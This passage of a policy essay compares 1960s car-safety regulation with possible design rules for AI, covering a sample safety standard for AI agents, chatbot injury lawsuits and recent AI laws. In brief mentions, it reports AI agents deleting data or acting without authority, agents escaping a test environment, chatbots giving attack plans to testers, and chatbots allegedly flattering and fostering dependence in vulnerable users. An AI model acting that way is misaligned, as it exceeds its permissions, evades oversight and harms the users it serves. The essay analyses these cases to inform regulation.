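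Money is a smaller obstacle than Weidinger's team suggests. Running one broad set of tests on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees and 20,000 hours of processor time, which is very little for a government, though a lot for a university department. Weidinger's team also repeats Nader's view that the car programme succeeded largely through enforcement, including the recall of millions of vehicles, but there is little evidence that recalls made cars much safer.

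The difficulties they list for AI seem more serious. A car has one main job, while people use a chatbot for almost anything, so it is hard to say what a test should measure. The same question can produce different answers, and some harms develop only over months of conversation. A tool with a narrow purpose avoids most of these problems. For the biased health-care tool, a regulator could turn the comparison that Obermeyer's team made into a test with a numerical limit. The test would require patients' records, but not a theory of how the model works.

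The objection also doesn't apply to features that limit harm, but for a different reason. If the software around a model copies every file before changing it, the copy exists regardless of what the user typed or how the model interpreted it. An inspector can check this directly because the protection depends on ordinary software, which engineers know how to test.

### Is the system the right thing to test?

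Kroll and colleagues accept that benchmarks are necessary, but they argue that even a perfect test of a model would test the wrong thing, because safety is a property of the whole system, including the company that runs it and the people who use it. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

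A benchmark tests a model on its own, much as the steering-column test checked one part of a car, but the model may then go into a hundred different products. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the reputation of its models, warns that people can exploit even a well-trained model through a tool with too many permissions. NHTSA exempted cars from the steering-column test if they protected an unbelted driver in a full barrier crash. It would similarly make sense to test AI products as sold, with their permissions and default settings.

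Kroll and colleagues also give reasons to doubt the alternative to benchmarks that Stanovsky and colleagues propose. Under that proposal, a human expert would oversee every high-risk use, such as diagnosis, with audits of the system's real outputs, and lower-risk uses would carry warnings. Stanovsky's team admits that the expert could become a rubber stamp. Kroll's team thinks this usually happens, because people who are not actively in control stop paying attention. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a failure of the larger system.

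Anthropic's data on its coding agent partly support this. New users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. Whether they step in at the right moments is unknown.

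Much of what Kroll's team wants cannot go into a design rule. No test reveals whether engineers feel free to report bad news, and an order to document a company's "safety culture" would probably produce the empty paperwork that the team warns about. But the team also writes that a voluntary benchmark is of little use if managers can release a product that has failed it. That complaint supports binding standards like those under the 1966 Act, which made it illegal for carmakers to release a car that had failed them.

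### A sample standard

The steering-column rules were enforceable because they addressed a known hazard and had a repeatable test, a numerical limit and a remedy already in production. An AI rule can be held to the same four requirements. The following standard, invented for illustration, would apply to any AI agent sold to the public that can change a user's stored files.

1. Within ten minutes of a restore command, the agent must return every file that it changed or deleted in the past seven days to its earlier content. It must keep any later change that a person has made, and save both versions if the two conflict.
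2. After a stop command, it must begin no new action once two seconds have passed.
3. It must not make a payment, or send a file or message outside the user's account, until the user has approved that particular action.

To test an agent, the laboratory installs it as sold, loads a standard set of files and replaces the model with a script. The script issues 3,000 commands that a badly mistaken model might issue, including deletions and attempts to send files to strangers. A second script edits some of the same files, as a colleague might. The laboratory then gives the stop and restore commands. The agent fails if it loses any file, starts any action after the stop command or lets any message out without approval.

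The script serves the same purpose as the concrete wall in a car crash test. The test assumes the model has made a mistake, so nobody has to predict how often it will. No model takes part, so the result can't depend on how a request is worded or on whether a model recognises the test. An agent that mishandled one command in 1,000 would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of handling all 3,000 commands correctly (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

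Here is how the sample compares with the rule about refusing requests for help with a weapon.

| What made a car standard enforceable | Sample standard for agents | Refuse 99 of 100 weapon requests |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard traced to a design feature | Partly: there are recorded cases but no count of losses | Partly: a harmful answer is easy to see, but its contribution to an attack is not |
| A test that any competent laboratory can repeat | Yes, if the rule defines "earlier content" closely | Weakly: wording, set-up and chance all move the score |
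| A numerical limit | Yes | Yes |
| A remedy already in production | In pieces | Models are trained to refuse, but not all do so consistently |

The sample's weakest point is its evidence of the hazard. Li and colleagues' collection includes real coding sessions in which agents deleted data or acted without authority, so the danger is real. But no one has measured the harm from lost files the way Cornell measured the harm to ejected passengers, so a regulator would struggle to show how much harm the standard would prevent.

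Repeatability depends on small details, as it did with the dummy's elbow. Waghmare and Sufi had to specify which parts of a database counted as its state before they could tell whether they had restored it. They then repeated all 32 trials and got the same results. Judgements about which actions are irreversible were much less consistent. When Sufi reviewed 148 of their draft labels with an AI model's help, he agreed with 75. Sufi co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent check, but it suggests that "no irreversible action without approval" would be too vague for a court that requires objective criteria. The third requirement therefore names payments and messages.

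Approvals also interrupt harmless work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs under a rule that paused before risky actions. The rule would have interrupted each harmless task about 1.6 times on average. In all 29 runs where they could link a successful attack to a particular action, it would have paused before that action. A simpler rule would have caught 18, but the whole difference came from the first rule treating anything the agent read on the web as a possible source of danger. Someone who has to click "approve" all day may stop paying attention, as Uber's safety driver did.

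The components of the remedy, such as backups, version histories and permission controls, already exist separately in everyday software, so the standard would mostly spread known devices, as the first car standards did. It is harder to restore an earlier state while keeping other people's later edits. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that developers test recovery procedures in advance and identify actions with no remedy before enabling them. Too little has been published about commercial agents to say how many would pass today.

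Enforcement would be harder than with cars in one respect, because many AI agents run on the developer's own computers and the developer can change them overnight. The government could buy a car and cut it in half without anyone's permission. With these agents, the regulator would need a legal right to connect its test script, and the developer would have to certify each new version.

The script also contains only the mistakes that somebody thought of. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment through a previously unknown flaw, which no list of 3,000 commands would have included. The sample standard protects against blunders, but it is much weaker against a capable model whose training leads it to search for a way out.

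A restore command can't undo a conversation either. For a chatbot user in crisis, the closest equivalent to a seat belt is the hand-over to human help. A laboratory could test part of that directly by triggering the hand-over a few hundred times and measuring how long a person takes to answer. But the system also has to start the hand-over at the right moment, which depends on whether the model recognizes the signs of a crisis in whatever words the user chooses. To test that, a regulator would again have to score the model on sample conversations, with all the uncertainty that Stanovsky's team found.

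## What part do injury lawsuits play in setting design rules?

A bereaved family can sue over how a chatbot answered a suicidal user, even though nobody has a reliable test for how it should answer. A court can decide, for one product and one death, whether the design was unreasonably dangerous. American courts did this for cars before and after the 1966 Act, and families are now asking them to do it for AI.

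### The Corvair suits

Nader began *Unsafe at Any Speed* with a lawsuit. Rose Pierini of Santa Barbara lost her left arm when her Corvair overturned in 1961, and she sued General Motors. In June 1964, after three days of trial, GM settled for $70,000. Nader took the settlement as a sign that GM feared what the trial would put on record. That may be right, but companies also settle when a badly injured plaintiff is likely to move a jury, even if the engineering evidence favors the company. In 1966 a Los Angeles judge ruled for GM in a Corvair case after a full trial.

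The suits still helped Nader by giving him named victims, sworn testimony and contact with lawyers who were paying engineers to study the suspension. But GM settled the Pierini case without admitting anything, and the settlement kept the evidence from coming out.

Nader's own suit against GM, over its investigation of him, produced better evidence. Discovery is the stage before trial when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. It brought out the detective's secret recording, in which GM's lawyer asked about Nader's politics, friends, drinking and "in fact, all facets of his life", according to Weingroff. But Nader filed the suit in November 1966, two months after Johnson signed the Act, so the recording came too late to affect the law. He promised to spend what was left of the settlement on monitoring GM, and said the company was "financing their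 own ombudsman".

### Did carmakers have to plan for crashes?

The Corvair plaintiffs said the car had caused their crashes. People who complained only that a car had protected them poorly in a crash had much less law to support them.

*Evans v. General Motors* concerned a driver who died when another car hit the side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon, which had an X-shaped frame and no side rails. His estate argued that side rails, which other makers used, would have protected him. In April 1966, two of three judges on the Seventh Circuit appeals court ruled that GM had no duty to fit them. They reasoned that a car's intended purpose did not include collisions, even if the maker could foresee them.

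Five months later, Congress included crash protection in the definition of a safe vehicle. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, rejected the reasoning of *Evans*. Erling Larsen had been in a head-on collision that drove the steering mechanism back into his head. He blamed his injuries on the solid steering shaft of his 1963 Corvair, which ran from ahead of the front tires to a point in front of his face. He did not claim that the suspension or anything else about the car had caused the crash.

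The judges in *Larsen* held that carmakers had to take reasonable care to limit injuries in crashes, because crashes were frequent and predictable, even though cars are not built to crash. A maker did not have to build a crash-proof car, and would owe compensation only for the injury its design had caused beyond what the crash would have done anyway. Most courts came to follow *Larsen*, and the Seventh Circuit abandoned its contrary ruling in *Evans* in 1977.

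The regulator acted before the courts on steering columns. Standards 203 and 204 had applied to new cars since the start of 1968, and the *Larsen* decision came that March. In practice, the decision helped people hurt in older cars or by hazards that no standard covered.

### What counts as a defective design?

A person who sues for negligence has to show that the maker was careless. Under strict liability, which American courts began applying to products generally in the 1960s, the plaintiff instead has to show that the product was defective, however careful the maker was.

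Courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. This works for a seat that collapses in a gentle bump, but few people have settled expectations about how a steering column should behave in a crash at 40 miles per hour. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if another feasible design would have prevented enough harm to be worth its cost. California lets plaintiffs use either test.

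Under the risk-utility test, a jury does much the same work as a regulator, but for one crash at a time. In 1974 Richard Dawson's police car, a Dodge Monaco, slid sideways into a steel pole, which crushed the cabin and paralysed him. A jury accepted that a continuous steel frame would have kept the pole out and awarded him about $2 million. Chrysler objected that such a frame would add more than 200 pounds and $300 to the car and make it absorb less energy in other kinds of crash. In *Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980), a federal appeals court upheld the award but complained that one jury could demand a stiffer car and the next a softer one, even though the maker had to build a single car for everybody.

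### When the product meets the federal standard

Dawson won although his car met the federal standards. The 1966 Act allowed this because its savings clause preserved common-law liability. A maker can still use compliance as evidence that its design was reasonable, and in the Wolmer case that evidence was enough to spare Chrysler from punitive damages.

The Supreme Court narrowed the clause in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in 1992. She was wearing her seat belts, but the car had no air bag, and she argued that this made it defective. When Honda built the car, Standard 208 required passive protection in only a tenth of each maker's cars and let the maker choose the type.

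The Court reasoned as follows:

1. The Act stopped states from setting different standards, but the savings clause implied that this ban did not cover ordinary injury suits.
2. The savings clause did not protect a suit that would defeat the purpose of a federal standard.
3. The regulator had deliberately chosen a gradual start and a mixture of devices. A legal duty to put an air bag in every car would have defeated both aims.

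Geier lost by five votes to four. The dissenters thought that a minimum standard should not stop states from requiring more, and that the majority had let a regulator's background explanations override state law.

In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) the Court let a suit proceed over a lap-only belt in a minivan, although the standard of the time let makers choose between that and a lap and shoulder belt. The regulator had allowed this choice mainly because lap and shoulder belts cost more, and it had no interest in keeping a mixture of belts on the road. A maker is therefore protected from such suits only when the freedom to choose was itself an important aim of the rule.

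A weak design rule for AI could leave injured people worse off than no rule, if a court decides that the weakness was a deliberate compromise. Chatbots currently have no federal design standard that could have this effect, though some bills in Congress would override state AI laws.

### The chatbot cases

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after long and sometimes sexual conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). She argued that the companies should be strictly liable because they could foresee how minors would use the product.

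Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first such suit against OpenAI in August 2025, after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from the people close to him. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also alleged that OpenAI had technology that could block conversations but did not use it when users talked about harming themselves. Of all the allegations in these cases, this one is closest to the complaint about rigid steering columns, because it concerns a remedy that the maker already had.

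Other families followed. In February 2026 a California judge joined the Raines' case with eleven others, in Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines opposed it, and the order put all twelve cases on hold until a new judge took over. The plaintiffs who asked for it blamed five features of ChatGPT:

- a memory that stores intimate personal details
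- a manner that imitates human empathy
- a tendency to flatter users and agree with them
- replies that prompt the user to continue the conversation
- constant availability, which can crowd out human relationships

Several of these are also reasons people like chatbots. Under the risk-utility test, plaintiffs would probably find it easier to challenge a missing safeguard than a chatbot's availability at all hours.

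Other suits concern violence. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a case over two deaths in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). People present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed 30 suits in September (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

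| Case | Main complaint about the product | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Unsafe design for minors | Settled in January, before any trial |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Fostered dependence; did not use existing blocking technology | Pending in San Francisco with the coordinated cases |
| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | The five features listed above | 33 suits, with more expected |
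| Federal case over two deaths | The chatbot's alleged role in the deaths | Going ahead separately since April |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI did not alert the police | Families of seven victims sued in April, 30 more plaintiffs in September |
| Florida State University shooting | Encouraged the gunman | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it |

The coordinated cases are likely to move slowly. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that there could be 50 or more cases, and the litigation could last for years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026).

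### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to products, but courts have usually treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out. If ChatGPT is a service, the families suing OpenAI have to prove negligence. OpenAI says it is a service, and whether it is one is a central question in the 33 cases now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

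The best-known ruling on whether an app counts as a product came in Garcia's case in May 2025. The judge decided that the Character.AI app was a product for claims arising from defects in its design, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions in it. The boy's conversations may have harmed him, but they were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", according to the passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

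The distinction between design and expression is sensible but hard to apply to a language model. If an app lets a child in without checking his age, that is clearly a feature of its design. When a chatbot flatters a despairing user, a defendant will call the flattery expression, but a plaintiff will call it design because it also results from how the company trained the model.

The ruling also carries limited weight. It decided a motion to dismiss, a stage at which a court assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true, as The Dispatch explains. It does not bind the California judge, and the companies settled before an appeals court could consider it. Courts have also disagreed about whether social media platforms are products, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Some judges in those cases examined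 one feature at a time, such as endless scrolling or missing parental controls, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says *Garcia* applied this method to AI. The method seems the most promising one for chatbots because courts don't have to decide whether the whole system is a product.

Winning on this point could still hurt OpenAI, because a company that calls its product a service invites comparison with the standards that doctors and lawyers have to meet. In March the insurer Nippon Life sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping someone conduct a lawsuit unsupervised. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* notes that the suit treats OpenAI as the provider of a professional service.

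### Free speech and the cause of a death

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment covered its chatbot's output. The judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. Tech Justice Law, the advocacy group that helped to represent Garcia, goes further and says the output is not protected because no human intends it. The group also acknowledges that the company could assert its users' free-speech rights. The question is still open, and the answer will affect regulation as well as lawsuits. If output is protected speech, a law that dictates what a chatbot may say about death would be hard to defend in court, while a law that requires an age check or a hand-over to a human counsellor would have a better chance of surviving.

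OpenAI's main defense against the Raines' lawsuit is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It told the court that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

A family could reply by citing *Larsen*, in which GM had to expect crashes even though its car had not caused Larsen's. A company with hundreds of millions of users likewise has to expect that some will be suicidal, and the family could argue that it owes those users a design that does not make things worse. The extra injury is hard to measure, however. Larsen could show where the steering wheel hit him, but the Raines have to persuade a jury that different replies would have kept their son alive, and his earlier suicidal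 thoughts make that harder. But the number of referrals is weaker evidence for OpenAI than it sounds, because a system that repeats the same advice 100 times without getting anyone else involved may have the defect the family alleges.

In a later case, the family's lawyers say that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, had no history of mental illness (Tech Justice Law, 2026). If that is correct, OpenAI can't use the same defence in his father's lawsuit.

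### Nine states against one company

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, but that each state filed in its own courts.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They say it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, citing the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with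 the states on policies for the whole industry.

A deception claim has an advantage over an injury claim, since a state usually does not have to prove that the product killed anyone in particular. But OpenAI could answer a deception claim by describing ChatGPT more modestly, without changing its design. The states also challenge some features directly, including flattery and imitation of human emotion, which they say the company uses to make users dependent.

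Lawsuits by states can produce something close to a design rule if enough of them end in the same settlement. In 1998 the largest cigarette makers settled with 46 states and accepted limits on their advertising. Such terms bind only the companies that sign, but they have an effect similar to a rule when those companies make nearly all the sales in the market.

### What a lawsuit can reach

Lawsuits are an effective way to obtain company documents. In a case about the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could burst in a rear-end collision, the jury saw Ford's crash tests and its estimates of what repairs would cost, which ranged from a few dollars to about $15 a car. No federal standard had required Ford to publish this information. In 1981 a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages in the case, *Grimshaw v. Ford*.

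Chatbot cases could be as revealing, because lawyers can demand training records and internal test results well before a trial. The Raines have also chosen to keep only selected parts of their son's conversations sealed, according to OpenAI (2025). By contrast, California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law. But plaintiffs can also agree to stay silent in exchange for money. Fortune (2026) reported that Garcia's case ended with undisclosed terms and no admission of liability, before a trial could make the companies' evidence public. Pierini's case had ended the same way sixty years earlier.

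Damages also put a price on harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that handing users over to human counsellors would cost a developer $30 million a year and prevent five deaths, and that courts award $10 million for each death. A developer that left out the hand-over would owe $50 million a year, so adding it would save money. But if only one family in four learns what the chatbot did, sues and wins, the damages fall to $12.5 million a year, and leaving out the hand-over becomes cheaper. A jury could restore the incentive by multiplying the damages by four, but it would need to know how many cases never reached a court.

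Almost none of the patients harmed by the biased health-care tool could sue, because they could not detect the bias. Another problem is that a catastrophe could cause more damage than any company could pay for. The economist Steven Shavell listed both problems in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) as reasons to prefer regulation. In favor of liability, he noted that makers often know more about their risks than a regulator does. This is true of AI developers at present.

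Four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, which Nader founded in 1971, are trying to get round these limits. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated November 12, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX and seeks a court order instead of damages. The complaint relies partly on recent break-ins by AI agents and partly on disasters that have not happened. It cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

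This suit covers several makers and future harm at once, which an injury suit can't do, but it faces serious obstacles. California lets private plaintiffs bring this kind of claim only if they have lost money or property themselves, so the groups will have to show such a loss. If they win, the judge will have to decide what five companies must do differently, without a regulator's staff or laboratories, and the order won't bind any other company.

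Injury suits can also place conflicting demands on a developer, as they did with Chrysler's frame. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs blame OpenAI for failing to alert the police about a user, while Tech Justice Law's latest suits accuse the company of invading users' privacy. Both complaints may be justified on their own facts, but somebody still has to decide when a chatbot company should read a conversation and call the authorities. A single rule written in advance would serve users better than a series of verdicts.

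### Substitute, preparation or delay?

Liability has the advantage over standards that it already exists and covers hazards nobody has thought of. A family can sue the month after a death, while the regulator needed 28 years to get an air bag into every car. But there is little evidence that lawsuits made cars safer. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell reviewed the research in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) and found no study showing that lawsuits had this effect, partly, they argued, because regulators and buyers already pushed carmakers towards safety. Those pressures are weaker for chatbots, so lawsuits might achieve more there, but they could not replace standards for harms that victims never notice.

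Lawsuits may make design standards easier to set. The Corvair suits helped Nader's campaign, though the standards for steering columns came far more from crash research than from court cases. The chatbot suits already give rule-makers two things they need, a list of suspect features and a way to obtain the records. But the suits are slow. The cases that Tech Justice Law has brought together concern GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. By the time a jury decides whether it was defective, the verdict may have little bearing on the chatbots then on sale. Findings about the software around the model, such as age checks and hand-overs, should stay relevant longer.

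The worry about delay is also reasonable. A company being sued has less reason to study its own failures, since the other side may obtain the results. Legislators can say that they are waiting for the courts. The company may also ask for a federal rule mainly to obtain protection like Honda's. But nine state courts could give nine different answers about ChatGPT, which gives OpenAI a practical reason to accept a single standard. The carmakers had a similar reason in 1966. Congress gave them uniform standards and preserved injured people's right to sue, and an AI law could do the same. After *Geier*, it would need an express provision that choosing an option allowed by a standard is no defence when a safer design was available.

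## Has exposure of AI harms led to binding design rules so far?

By December 2026, public exposure of AI harms had produced very few design rules. It had led to hearings, many bills in Congress and a few state laws on companion chatbots, which people use as a friend or partner. Most binding AI law requires developers to follow a procedure or publish a document, and Congress has not given any agency the power to set safety standards for AI systems.

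### The conditions of 1966, applied to AI

Several conditions helped to turn criticism of cars into a law. AI meets some of them, but not the political one.

| Condition | Cars, 1965–66 | AI, 2025–26 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented harm | An agreed and rising count of deaths | Named victims and break-ins, but no agreed count | Partly |
| Known remedies | On sale or close to it | Available for some harms, not for loss of control | Partly |
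| A public advocate | Nader, with one list of demands | Parents, former employees and pressure groups, with different demands | Yes, but divided |
| A hostile or clumsy industry response | GM's detectives | Subpoenas to critics and a leaked draft bill, but companies also ask for rules | Partly |
| Legislative champions | Ribicoff and Magnuson | Several pairs from opposite parties | Yes |
| Broad political agreement | The president's own bill and unanimous votes | The president and the Speaker of the House resist | No |

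Legislators have plenty of cases to describe to voters, including the suicides of chatbot users and the Hugging Face hack. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, added a test. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that investigators posing as attackers obtained usable plans for bombing a target and sabotaging the power grid from four leading chatbots, in under 12 hours each time. Like a sled test, this is evidence of a hazard, not a count of injuries. It also suggests that training models to refuse dangerous requests, the usual remedy, is still unreliable, whereas stop functions and backups are ordinary engineering by comparison.

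No single person has played Ralph Nader's role in exposing the harms of AI. In September 2025, the parents of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer told a Senate subcommittee how their sons had died after long conversations with chatbots. A year later, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that they feared their own products could threaten human existence. Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune began work on a bill largely because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

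These advocates want different things. The parents want chatbots that are safe for children, and some of the employees want the whole industry to slow down. A coalition letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), comes closest to Nader's position. Its signatories include Public Citizen, which Nader founded, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They ask Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory and enforceable standards. Nader could point to a specific car part, the steering column, but the letter does not name a feature that every AI system should have.

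The AI industry has made mistakes, but none as damaging as GM's investigation of Nader. In 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin said it demanded his private messages about a California safety bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, had been funding its critics. The episode resembles GM's, but Calvin described it publicly in October, after the governor had signed the bill, so it could not strengthen the law as the GM scandal did.

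AI companies are also harder to cast as opponents of regulation, because several of them ask for it. OpenAI has endorsed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In 1966 the carmakers asked for mandatory standards only after their position had collapsed. A company that asks early has a better chance of shaping the law and is harder to accuse of stonewalling.

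AI legislation has several champions in Congress. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, lists three bills with sponsors from both parties. One, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In a letter to congressional leaders, they cite the summer's hacks and argue that industry-run evaluations are not enough.

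The last condition has not been met. In September 2026 President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should not smother American innovation. According to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), many in the administration fear that a pause would help China and sink a stock market that depends heavily on AI. These concerns deserve consideration as arguments against slowing the whole industry, but they have much less force against requiring a working stop function.

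### What followed the Facebook documents

Social media is the closest test of whether exposing harms leads to design rules for software. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before she left. One slide about Instagram, which Facebook owned, read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on October 5. She argued that the danger lay in the design of the software that chose what people saw, and not only in what other users posted. Senators of both parties praised her.

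The federal response was small. Blumenthal and a Republican, Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care in designing features that could harm minors, such as endless scrolling. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The laws Congress did pass dealt with other matters. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a request.

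States went further, but courts blocked some of their rules. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 required companies to assess the risks to children of each online service before launch. A federal judge blocked it in September 2023, before it took effect. The following year an appeals court agreed that the risk assessments probably violated the First Amendment, because they made companies give the government their opinions about harmful content. In 2024 California restricted a specific feature, feeds that select posts for minors based on their past behaviour, and in 2025 the same appeals court let most of that law stand.

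The two California rulings bear directly on AI. A duty to report on the harm that speech may do can be harder to defend in court than a rule about a feature, although legislators often choose process requirements like this because they seem more modest. This doesn't threaten every AI risk assessment, because a report on whether a model can help an attacker break into a power station is very different from an opinion about which posts upset teenagers. Assessments of companion chatbots are closer to that kind of opinion, so they are more open to challenge.

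The evidence is part of the reason so much exposure produced so little federal law. The one-in-three figure came from girls' self-reports in a survey, and Facebook replied that it covered only girls who already had body image problems. Facebook also said that on most of the issues in the survey, more struggling girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Nobody had measured the harm from a particular feature, as Cornell had measured the harm from ejection from cars. Lawmakers also had no equivalent of the collapsible steering column to require, because the feature that critics blamed was close to the core of the product.

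Law and politics also held back binding design rules. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post, so fewer cases got far enough to expose company records. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3, but the bill stalled in the House because its leaders didn't want it. Civil liberties groups feared that platforms would meet the bill's duty of care by hiding lawful material, such as advice for gay teenagers. Some Republicans feared that platforms would hide conservative opinions, and House Speaker Mike Johnson shared their concerns about free speech.

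AI regulation is in a better position on two of these points. Section 230 was written to cover other people's posts, while a chatbot produces its own words. Some remedies also apply outside the conversation, such as limits on an agent's permissions or age checks. But House leaders and the president could still block an AI bill.

### What the binding rules require

California's SB 243 is the clearest case of exposure leading to an AI law. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, three months after Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. Garcia campaigned for it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

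This law is unusual among AI laws because it requires some features. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. It must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide that includes referring users at risk to a crisis service. It must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

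The reminder and the referral are equipment standards, and nobody has shown that the reminder protects anyone. The most important requirement, preventing dangerous replies, has no test or pass mark. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support because it thought late amendments had weakened the bill too much.

SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, took effect on the same day. It applies to developers that train models with more than a set amount of computing power. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, but each developer decides what its framework contains. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the state chose transparency and disclosure over controls or limits on capability because it believed later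 policy would need the information.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same model and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is the strictest of the three because it also requires independent audits of large developers. Audits are useful for establishing whether a company did what it promised, but they do not set requirements for what a safe system must do.

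The European Union's AI Act is the nearest thing to the 1966 Act, since it treats many AI systems as products. For uses it calls high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices, it requires the following, among other things:

- The system must automatically record events while it runs.
- People must be able to oversee it and halt it, through a "stop" button or something similar.
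- It must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and keep technical documentation.

The first two requirements resemble equipment standards. The third would be a performance standard if it had a number and a test. The Act leaves much of that detail to European standards bodies, and a provider that follows their finished standards will be presumed to comply. Providers of most of these systems declare their own conformity. The GW Regulatory Studies Center contrasts this with the outside assessment in an American draft bill, but carmakers have certified their own cars in much the same way since the 1960s. In 1968, however, carmakers had a figure of 2,500 pounds to certify against, while the Act sets no such number for its third requirement.

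| Law | Product property | Process | Disclosure | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | AI notice, break reminders for minors, crisis referral | Suicide protocol | Published protocol, annual reports | January 2026; reports from July 2027 |
| California SB 53 | None | Follow a safety framework of the developer's own | Publish the framework, report serious incidents | January 2026 |
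| New York RAISE Act | None | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | January 2027 |
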